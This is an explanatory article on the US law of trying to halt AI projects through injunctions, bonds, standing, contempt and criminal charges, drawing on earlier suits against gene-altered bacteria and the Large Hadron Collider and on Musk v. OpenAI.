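# Halting an AI project and the law: injunctions, lawsuits and arrests

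## The legal background: injunctions, standing and criminal charges

People who think an AI project is dangerous have tried to stop it through lawsuits, government orders, protests at company offices and action by insiders. Most of these attempts took place in the United States between 2024 and 2026, and the law that governs them is much older than the technology.

Suppose three people want a company to stop training a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The first sues, and must persuade a judge that the law gives her a claim and that the project threatens her in particular. The second, a protester, chains the company's front door shut. He faces arrest and a criminal charge, and his fear of the model may not be a defense. The third, an engineer at the company, halts the training run herself. She will probably lose her job, and the company may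 sue her or report her to the police.

### How a plaintiff wins an injunction

The person who sues wants an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction is a remedy, so it requires a legal claim, such as breach of contract, violation of a consumer statute, or public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community). A plaintiff who wins at trial can get a permanent injunction. But a lawsuit can take years and a training run may take months, so much of the litigation is over a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Florida courts call this a temporary injunction.

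The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and several other plaintiffs sued the US Navy over its use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, arguing that the Navy first had to prepare a full environmental impact statement. A district judge let the exercises continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, which required it to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff must show that she is likely to succeed on the merits, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships tips in her favor, and that an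 injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable when money paid later could not compensate for it.

Under *Winter*, a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. The lower courts had required only a possibility of such harm when the plaintiff had a strong legal case, and Roberts called that standard too lenient. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI often argues from a modest probability of an enormous loss. The expected loss may be very large, but on a literal reading of *Winter* the plaintiff must show that the harm is likely before its size counts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented on this point and would have kept a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal claim makes up for a lower likelihood of harm.

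One remark in the majority opinion helps plaintiffs who oppose a new technology. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". Opponents of a frontier model can argue that their case does involve such an activity. It is unclear how much the remark would help them, because Roberts was discussing an environmental statute meant to produce information about unknown effects.

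Even proof of harm may not be enough to win an injunction. The district judge in the sonar case had found irreparable injury to a "near certainty", but the plaintiffs still lost because the majority gave more weight to the Navy's need for realistic training and deferred to the officers who testified about it. Roberts also reasoned that the plaintiffs' legal claim was that the Navy owed the public an impact statement, and that a breach of that duty gave no basis for stopping the exercises while the Navy wrote one. A plaintiff who sues an AI company over a missing disclosure or a misleading advertisement has the same difficulty if she asks the judge to halt development.

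By contrast, the Third Circuit's *Boynes v. Limetree Bay Ventures LLC* (2024) shows the kind of evidence that can win an injunction. An oil refinery on St. Croix had sprayed oil over nearby homes and into residents' drinking-water cisterns. The district judge ordered two companies to give bottled water to those who could not afford it, and the appeals court agreed. The companies' own witnesses admitted finding oil on the properties, and their lawyer conceded that money could not compensate people who had to use the water. Opponents of an AI model that has not finished training have no comparable evidence of existing damage.

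Federal appeals courts disagree about whether *Winter* ended the sliding scale. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still lets a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits win an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in her favor. She must also show that irreparable harm is likely.

California's state courts use a looser test with two factors: the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the harm she would suffer without an order compared with the harm the defendant would suffer under one. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), Justice Marvin Baxter explained that a stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but that a court can't grant the order if the claim has no chance of succeeding. In that case a school district had run out of money and planned to close six weeks early, and the court agreed that the state had to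 ensure its 31,500 students could finish the term. In principle, the test suits a plaintiff who fears a very large harm, because the size of the harm can make up for doubts about her legal theory. She still has to show that the harm is likely to occur before trial.

California courts treat governments seeking injunctions more favorably. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste company from dumping materials its permit did not cover. Chief Justice Rose Bird wrote that when legislators have expressly authorized injunctions against a violation, and a government shows that it will probably prove one, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms on each side. The waste company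 could not show such harm, because it would lose a good deal of revenue but could still process the wastes its permit allowed. An AI company ordered to stop all development would have a better argument, but one ordered to change a single product might not.

Florida is stricter with private plaintiffs. Under the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrown, LLC* (2021), they must prove all four elements: a substantial likelihood of success, irreparable harm, service to the public interest, and the lack of an adequate remedy at law, which in practice means that damages would not suffice. The court threw out an injunction that a would-be marijuana seller had won because its legal claims were weak, and did not consider the other elements. A suit against OpenAI may depend on whether the state itself must also prove all four. Attorney General James Uthmeier argued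 in a motion of September 28, 2026, that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success, because the consumer-protection statute he is enforcing expressly provides for injunctions, WPTV reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

Even a preliminary injunction takes time, since both sides file papers and argue. In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary restraining order (TRO), which lasts days or weeks, until the court can hear both sides on a preliminary injunction. A federal TRO expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, according to the reference page *FRCP 65 Injunctions*. Under the California Courts' *Rule 3.1150* (2026), an applicant for a TRO must also obtain an order to show cause, which requires the opponent to come to court and explain why the judge should not grant an injunction. Florida abolished the TRO as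 a separate procedure in 1984. Under *Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610*, a judge can grant a temporary injunction without notice to the other side if the danger is immediate. The other side can then ask the court to lift it and get a hearing within five days of asking.

### The security bond

A judge grants a preliminary injunction before anyone has proved the case, and may turn out to be wrong. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* therefore allow such an order only if the applicant gives security, in an amount the court considers proper, to cover the losses of a party wrongly restrained. The security is usually a bond, which the plaintiff buys from an insurer for a fee and often collateral. In *Boynes*, the Third Circuit explained that the bond is required because it creates a fund for the defendant, which also caps what the defendant can recover, and because it makes the plaintiff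 think carefully before accepting an early order.

Almost no one could afford an injunction against a large AI company if the bond had to cover the company's full loss. When the Trump administration barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's models in early 2026, the company argued that the ban could cost it billions in lost revenue, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). That dispute concerned the government and its contractors. A developer ordered to stop training new models could claim losses at least as large and ask for a bond to match.

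Judges can set a lower bond, sometimes a far lower one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Claude S. Brinegar* (1975), an environmental group and thirteen neighbors of San Francisco's airport sued to stop the construction of a terminal and a garage. The district judge required a bond of $4.5 million to protect the city against inflation, lost rent and other costs of delay. The appeals court cut it to $1,000, stressing that the plaintiffs had limited means, that the defendant was a government, and that the suit rested on a statute with a strong policy of environmental protection. Opponents of a private AI company can rely on their limited means, but perhaps not on either of the other two reasons.

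Later decisions on bonds have been less generous to plaintiffs. The St. Croix residents had to post $50,000 for the first thousand households and $50 for each one after that. This was well below the cost of the water, but the Third Circuit approved it only because the district judge had specifically found that the residents could not pay more and had weighed the hardships on each side. In 2010, the Seventh Circuit refused to give nonprofit organizations a blanket exemption, even when they act in the public interest, according to LexPlug's *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service Case Brief*.

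Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 529*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a judge who grants an injunction must also require an undertaking, which is the plaintiff's promise to pay the defendant's damages up to a stated amount. If the amount proves too low and the plaintiff does not increase it in time, the judge must dissolve the injunction. In a case summarized by the law firm Severson, people seeking public records had to post a bond to stop the routine destruction of old files, and the appeals court saw no conflict between that requirement and their freedom of speech.

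Governments are mostly exempt from these requirements when they sue. The United States owes no security in federal court, and California's section exempts public entities. Florida judges may excuse the state from a bond, and the Florida statute *Injunctions sought by the state pursuant to statute shall issue without bond* (2024) makes the exemption automatic when the state sues under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. This is one reason a state attorney general is a more serious threat to an AI company than a nonprofit with the same complaint.

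A government facing an injunction can ask for a bond, like any other defendant. In March 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum instructing federal agencies to request security equal to the government's full potential costs, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The judge still decides the amount. A year later Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic against the federal ban, and in the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California she set the company's bond at $100. She also stayed (delayed) the order for seven days, giving the government time to appeal.

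### Contempt

Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which can be civil or criminal, as the law firm Barnes Walker notes in *Preliminary Injunction Standard Requirements*. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so a judge may fine a company for each day it disobeys or jail a person until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, even if the party later complies. A party who believes an injunction is wrong generally must obey it while appealing.

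An injunction has to be exact because people can go to jail for violating it. *Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610* requires the order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. The order binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with them. Federal law is much the same. An order to "stop dangerous AI research" would hardly be specific enough, but an order against training runs above a stated amount of computing power might be. The Northern District of California, for example, named the directives that agencies could no longer enforce against Anthropic, and gave the government until April 6, 2026 to certify in writing that it had complied.

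### Standing

A plaintiff in federal court must first show standing, the right to bring the case. The Constitution limits federal judges to actual cases and controversies, and in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court drew a three-part test from that limit. The plaintiff must show that she has suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and that a ruling in her favor is likely to relieve the injury.

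The plaintiffs in the whale case met this requirement by filing declarations that they went on whale-watching trips, studied marine mammals and photographed them, because caring about whales was not enough to let them sue. Roberts treated these activities as a legitimate interest. A person who fears that a future model will cause a disaster has more trouble with each part of the test. Her injury has not happened yet, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that the harm was certainly impending. Everyone else faces the same danger, which does not always bar a suit but makes the injury look less like her own. The company can also argue that its rivals would build the same model anyway, so an order against one developer would not remove the risk. Someone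 already injured by an existing product avoids most of these problems, though her injury may support only an order about that product.

State courts can be more open, because the federal limit on standing does not apply to them and each state sets its own rules. In the California Supreme Court's *Common Cause v. Board of Supervisors* (1989), the plaintiffs wanted a county to use its employees to register voters, which would benefit the public at large. California also has a special standing rule that matters to suits against AI companies. A state government usually needs no injury of its own to sue in its own courts under a statute that authorizes the suit.

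The difference affects which court each side prefers. A company sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court. But if the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge has no power to decide the case and must send it back, which is called remand. A defendant who has just moved a case may therefore be reluctant to argue that the plaintiff has no injury.

### Criminal charges

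If a protester at the company's door is charged with a crime, the government brings the case and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The company is a witness and possibly a victim. It cannot drop the charges, although prosecutors may consider its wishes.

A criminal case often begins with an arrest. For a minor offense, the police commonly release the person with a citation, a written notice to appear in court on a given date. After an arrest or citation, a prosecutor reviews the evidence and may decline to proceed or may file a complaint, the document that sets out the charges. (A civil suit also begins with a "complaint", which the plaintiff writes.) At the first hearing, the arraignment, the defendant learns the charges and enters a plea. The judge may attach conditions to release, such as a stay-away order that requires the defendant to keep away from a company's premises or particular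 people. If the defendant misses a court date, the judge can issue a bench warrant, which authorizes the police to arrest him and bring him to court, even if the original offense would never have led to jail.

The consequences depend on the charge. A misdemeanor, such as most trespassing, carries at most a fine and a county jail term, which in California is less than a year. A felony can bring a longer sentence, often in state prison, and a record that affects employment and the right to own a gun. Prosecutors in California can charge some offenses as either. Felony cases usually have an extra step before trial, in which a grand jury, or a judge at a preliminary hearing, decides whether the evidence justifies continuing.

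The engineer who halts the run can also face criminal charges. Federal and Californian statutes punish certain kinds of deliberate damage to computer systems, and permission to use a system for work does not necessarily include permission to disrupt it. Her liability depends on what her job allowed her to do and what she did. Declining to start a run is a matter for her employer, but deleting the model's files may lead to prosecution. The company can also sue her for its losses, whether or not anyone files charges.

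Motive matters less in criminal law than protesters and engineers might expect. Most offenses consist of an act and a state of mind, such as intending to block an entrance. Motive is the reason behind the intention. A man who chains a door to prevent human extinction intends to chain it just as much as a man who does it out of spite. His motive does not by itself make him innocent, though it may persuade a prosecutor to offer a lenient deal or a judge to impose a lighter sentence, and it may win over a juror.

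A legal defense can lead to acquittal if it succeeds. Some defenses deny part of the charge, for example because the defendant was somewhere else or honestly believed he had permission. Others admit the act but claim it was justified. The most important of these for people who fear AI is the necessity defense, the claim that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater, imminent harm. If the defendant offers too little evidence of necessity, a judge can keep the defense from the jury and may then exclude expert testimony about the dangers of AI as irrelevant to whether the defendant committed the act, such as blocking a door.

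## Earlier attempts to stop a feared technology in court: gene-altered bacteria and the Large Hadron Collider

Before anyone sued an AI company, people had asked American judges to stop two scientific experiments. In 1984 one group held up a field test of gene-altered bacteria. In 2008 two men tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they thought could destroy the Earth, and lost. Both suits, like the Navy sonar case, relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it.

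### The frost experiment

Some bacteria that live on crops trigger frost. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to remove this trait by altering the bacteria's genes, then apply the altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans in northern California. If these bacteria displaced the natural ones, farmers would have a longer growing season. As far as the courts knew, nobody had ever released a genetically engineered organism outdoors.

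The university received money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for genetic research, so it needed the agency's approval. NIH had banned such releases in 1976. In an environmental impact statement on its rules, it had warned that an escaped organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it. In 1978 it allowed its director to make exceptions. When its advisory committee first discussed the Berkeley proposal, members worried about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, and backed it by only 7 votes to 5. The director postponed approval. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favor, and the director approved the test in June 1983.

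That September the Foundation on Economic Trends, two other environmental groups, the activist Jeremy Rifkin and one other individual sued the federal officials responsible. They argued that NIH had skipped the review NEPA requires. An agency must write a full impact statement if its action will significantly affect the environment, and it usually writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether one is needed. On May 18, 1984, a week before the planned start, the district judge stopped the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving any other release.

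In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld the order against the Berkeley test. NIH had addressed the risk of the bacteria spreading beyond the test plot in one sentence of the committee's minutes. That sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal, conceded that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but said that few live cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody at NIH had considered what the bacteria might do if they spread. Wright quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk". He ruled that an agency must examine a risk of that kind before dismissing it, but he did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

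The university objected that NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright replied that a judge could stop the university too, because it could not lawfully run the test without valid federal approval, and NIH's approval would not be valid until the agency had done its review. The plaintiffs had not commented when NIH invited the public to, but Wright excused this because the first release of an engineered organism was so important. He also treated the lack of an adequate review as an irreparable injury in itself. A plaintiff could not count on that today, since Roberts later decided that a missing impact statement did not justify restricting the Navy's sonar exercises.

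Wright struck down the ban on approving other releases. The district judge had reasoned that NIH should have prepared an impact statement when it relaxed its rules in 1978, and another for the whole series of experiments it was about to consider. But Wright wrote that the 1978 change had not committed NIH to anything, and that a careful review of each experiment might be enough. He warned the agency that it had to at least consider a study of the whole program, and that another careless approval would justify another injunction. The ban had never covered experiments that private companies voluntarily submitted to NIH, because the district judge doubted that the court had jurisdiction over them.

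Judge George MacKinnon concurred with some irritation. He thought that an organism so similar to ones already living in the fields seemed to present no risk, and that the foundation could have got its answers from NIH by asking in time. He wrote that it would be a "national catastrophe" if litigants crippled genetic engineering through delay.

The injunction caused a delay, but it lasted only until NIH completed a proper assessment. In March 1986 a federal district court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for tests of altered bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The first approved field test began in 1987, after officials in Monterey County, California, forced one planned test to move.

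### The collider

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed their suit in Honolulu on March 21, 2008, without a lawyer. Wagner had studied physics and done cosmic-ray research at Berkeley. The plaintiffs described three ways the collider might end the world. It might start a reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. It might create a microscopic black hole into which the Earth would fall. Or it might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, and set off another runaway reaction. They acknowledged that other scientists did not expect any of these outcomes.

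The collider belonged to CERN, a European research organization, but the plaintiffs mainly targeted its American partners: the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, a government laboratory near Chicago. They wanted to block the start-up until a safety report and an environmental assessment were complete, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. Wagner believed an order against Fermilab and the Energy Department, which helped supply the magnets, would shut the machine down. One of the plaintiffs did not know whether CERN would appear in court and had named it to save money, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

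Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* on September 26, 2008. The Large Hadron Collider had started up earlier that month and broken down after nine days, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009).

NEPA requires an impact statement only for a "major Federal action", so Gillmor looked at how much of the money was American and how much control the United States had. The United States had contributed $531 million to construction, about 9 percent of a stated cost of $5.84 billion, and in an earlier case 10 percent had been too little. Money that the agencies planned to spend later did not count. The United States was a non-voting observer on CERN's council, and the parts it had supplied were already in Geneva under CERN's control. Gillmor concluded that there was no major federal action and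 she therefore had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had also invoked a European precautionary principle, but no treaty or statute had made it part of American law.

Gillmor did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether they were right about the physics. She wrote that the scientific debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed NEPA so that people could hold it in federal court, and that the debate belonged in the political process.

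Wagner appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges ruled in 2010 that he lacked standing, a question Gillmor had left open. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints their short decision in full. They held that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that gives a person standing. He would have failed the rest of the *Lujan* test anyway. CERN had built the collider and ran it, so the lack of an American impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and an order against the American agencies would not affect the collider. CERN was not a party because the plaintiffs had never properly served it with the lawsuit.

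Opponents did no better in Europe. According to *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), CERN had immunity by treaty in Switzerland, a German suit had failed and was on appeal in early 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a brief email without giving reasons.

### Judging a dispute among experts

Johnson wanted to know what a judge should do if such a case got past the preliminary issues. Courts rarely stop an activity merely because it is dangerous, when it breaks no specific rule. But he found a strong precedent for doing so in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A railroad in eastern Kentucky wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars supporting its mine, because the mountainside might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, thinking it too unlikely that a slide would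 hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, that sentence would cover black holes and AI. But mines do collapse when miners remove the supports, and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. The doubt was whether a slide would reach the railroad and whether a train would be there. In the collider case, the two sides disputed whether the danger existed at all.

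A judge cannot settle that kind of dispute by checking the calculations. A hearing on a preliminary injunction may take place ten days after the defendant gets notice, and one CERN physicist seemed to doubt that even physicists from other fields could follow the main safety paper. Johnson thinks expert witnesses are little help because nearly all of them fear either for their careers or for their lives. The Supreme Court's criteria for screening scientific testimony also work badly here. One is whether anyone can test the theory, but the only real test would be to run the experiment. Another is whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Most particle physicists accepted CERN's assurances, but the plaintiffs were challenging those physicists' judgment.

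Johnson proposed that judges examine the scientists and their methods instead of the physics. A judge would ask how new the underlying theory is, how easily a mistake could have slipped into the work, whether the organization discourages doubt, and who has something to gain. He cited the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which investigators blamed on NASA's culture as much as on the foam that struck the craft.

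The argument that the collider was safe had to be revised repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 theorists showed that the collider might, if space has extra dimensions. The next argument was that any black holes would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned this in 2004, CERN stopped relying on it, and by 2008 the safety argument rested partly on observations of white dwarf stars. Johnson thought a disaster was unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a hearing, and he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

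Johnson's questions test how far to trust an assurance of safety, which is different from how dangerous the project is. Almost all frontier research involves new theory, revised arguments and experts with careers at stake, so a judge could use these questions to stop nearly any of it. Revised safety arguments may even be a good sign, if they show that the scientists listened to their critics. Johnson himself warned that judges who halt whatever they can't understand would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors, but he did not say how much doubt should be enough to halt a project. His questions seem better suited to deciding whether a project needs more study than whether to ban it.

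### A small chance of a vast loss

Another approach is to compare the costs of the two mistakes a judge can make. Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a contract dispute over surgical staplers. A manufacturer had cut off its distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract alive until trial. Posner upheld it, and wrote that a judge should grant such an order only if

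P × (harm to the plaintiff if denied) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant if granted)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial and both harms are irreparable. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting it. A plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning must therefore face more than one and a half times as much harm as the defendant. The judge can add harm to other people on either side. Posner presented the formula as a summary of the usual four factors and not as a new legal standard.

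Suppose a plaintiff wants to stop an AI training run. P is her chance of winning the lawsuit, so the chance of a catastrophe has to go into the harm. Say that she has a 10 percent chance of winning, that a halt until trial would cost the company $10 billion, and that the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction before then. Posner, writing later about catastrophic risks, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very conservative. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is worth $600 billion, so:

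- If the judge wrongly refuses: 0.1 × $600 billion = $60 billion
- If the judge wrongly grants: 0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion

The formula favors an injunction even though the plaintiff will probably lose at trial and the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. If the other figures stay the same, it favors an injunction whenever the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 6,700.

Under *Winter* she loses, because a 1 in 1,000 chance does not make the harm likely, however large the loss.

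The formula helps her only if the judge counts everyone else's loss as well as her own. Johnson noted that economists who study the wages of dangerous jobs find that workers value their own lives at roughly $5 million. At that value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of her death counts as a loss of only $5,000. A judge who counts the rest of humanity on her side should also count anyone who would suffer from a delay on the company's side.

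Judge Luther Swygert dissented in the stapler case and complained that nobody could measure P or the harms. Posner had never put numbers into his formula. The objection is much stronger when the harm is extinction, as Johnson showed with Posner's cost-benefit analysis of an accelerator on Long Island. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction per year for ten years and a discounted loss of $500 trillion, for an expected loss of $500 million. Including that loss turned a net benefit of $400 million into a net cost of $100 million. Johnson raised the research benefits from $2.1 billion to $3 billion, lowered the cost of extinction to $180 trillion, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Johnson's guesses were as reasonable as Posner's. If extinction is an infinite loss, even a one in a trillion chance of it is enough to stop any project.

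If plaintiffs must show that harm is likely, judges do not have to do this arithmetic. But read literally, that requirement would let a company proceed with a project that had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

The formula also shows why a procedural claim is useful. A plaintiff who must prove that a project is unreasonably dangerous will have a low P if the danger is remote, so the remoteness counts against her twice. If she only has to prove that an agency skipped a required study, she can have a high P without proving much about the danger. If the opponent of the training run had a 90 percent chance of winning, the formula would favor her at any chance of extinction above about 1 in 540,000.

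The required study can cover improbable disasters. The federal Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ 1986) told agencies to evaluate unlikely but catastrophic effects if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". The council also dropped an older requirement to analyze the worst case. It withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025, but the statute remains.

The foundation stopped a project because an agency had missed a procedural duty. Wagner and Sancho predicted that the collider would end the world, but they could not stop it. Opponents of AI will find the foundation's success hard to repeat, because a company that trains a model with its own money generally needs no federal approval, so there is no agency review to challenge. Where there is a review, a victory may last only until the agency finishes its study.

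## Musk v. OpenAI: a co-founder asks a court to block a company's plans

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not need a federal agency's approval to train its models. But it began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a charity has legal duties that an ordinary business does not. Elon Musk, one of its founders and early donors, sued to enforce those duties and stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. He did not ask the court to end AI development, and his own company, xAI, was building the same technology.

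By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. Musk started xAI in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, first in a California state court and then in federal court. That November he added new claims and defendants, including Microsoft, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

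### What Musk asked for and why he lost

The motion asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to forbid four things until the case ended:

- agreements that kept investors from funding OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI
- overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and any use of sensitive information that passed between them
- steps toward converting the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, or transfers of its important assets
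- business between the nonprofit and any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest

Even if the court had granted all four of Musk's requests, OpenAI could have kept training models, though perhaps with less money. The requests were still very broad. At a February 2025 hearing, the judge told Musk's lawyers that their wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

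She refused all four on March 4, 2025, and explained why in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

The investor claim relied on the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund rivals. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had no standing to bring this claim, because he had shown no antitrust injury of his own and xAI was a separate company. xAI's main evidence was three news articles, which she gave little weight because they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. xAI admitted that it could not get any investor to confirm the allegation in a sworn declaration. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told certain investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active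 stake in a competitor. The judge also saw no irreparable harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

The claim about the boards relied on the Clayton Act, which bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and a Microsoft employee, Deannah Templeton, had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's. But Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and Templeton gave up her seat in July 2024, four months before Musk added the claim. The plaintiffs had no evidence that either arrangement would resume, so they lacked standing.

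They also lacked standing to make the fourth request. California lets only certain people sue over self-dealing at a nonprofit: the attorney general, the corporation itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis had both left OpenAI's board, and the attorney general had not answered their request for permission to sue.

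The remaining question was whether to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use the money for its intended purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put the donations at more than $44 million, although the figure at trial was $38 million. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others made a firm commitment to keep it a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI pointed to signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

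Musk did much better on the rest of the *Winter* test. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, an injunction would serve the public interest and the balance of hardships would favor him. She agreed that using the public's money, in the form of tax-deductible gifts, to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm. She also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that a donor could have standing to enforce such a trust. But she noted that Musk had weakened his claim of irreparable harm that February, when he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

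A plaintiff with even odds of winning might have expected a better result, since Posner's formula would then favor whichever side would suffer more from a mistake, and the Ninth Circuit still uses a sliding scale. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the sliding-scale test but did not explain why Musk failed it. Perhaps she thought the hardships could not tip sharply in his favor while the existence of the trust was in doubt. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the opinion to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

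She offered to hold a fast trial on the charity claim in the fall of 2025, but the trial did not start until April 27, 2026. By then OpenAI had restructured into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, neither of whom objected. Musk now had to ask the court to undo the restructuring instead of blocking it.

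### The exclusion of extinction testimony

Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to understand why anyone would found a charity to develop AI safely. Their expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions: that AI is powerful and transformative, that it poses substantial risks unless people get better at understanding and controlling it, that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue it despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

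OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell entirely. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated March 25, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed his first three opinions and excluded the fourth. Russell had not examined OpenAI's own safety practices, but the judge thought his general evidence could still help a jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. The fourth opinion cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Musk's side conceded that Russell did not adopt those estimates, and an expert may not simply pass on hearsay. The judge added that the danger of unfair prejudice from unsupported probabilities substantially outweighed their value as evidence.

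An expert who had calculated his own probability of human extinction would avoid the hearsay problem. But he would have to defend his method, and nobody has a well-tested one.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on April 30, before the jurors came in. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). He argued that OpenAI presented itself as trying to prevent this. Gonzalez Rogers replied that there were risks, but that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She said a federal court might hold that trial one day. She also thought plenty of people would not want to leave humanity's future in Musk's hands.

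The legal questions were whether Musk's gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it, and the probability of extinction would not settle either one. Still, Molo had an argument that if donors gave money to protect humanity from AI, the size of the danger helps explain what they thought they were paying for. The first three opinions addressed some of this with less risk that frightened jurors would decide the case for reasons unrelated to those questions.

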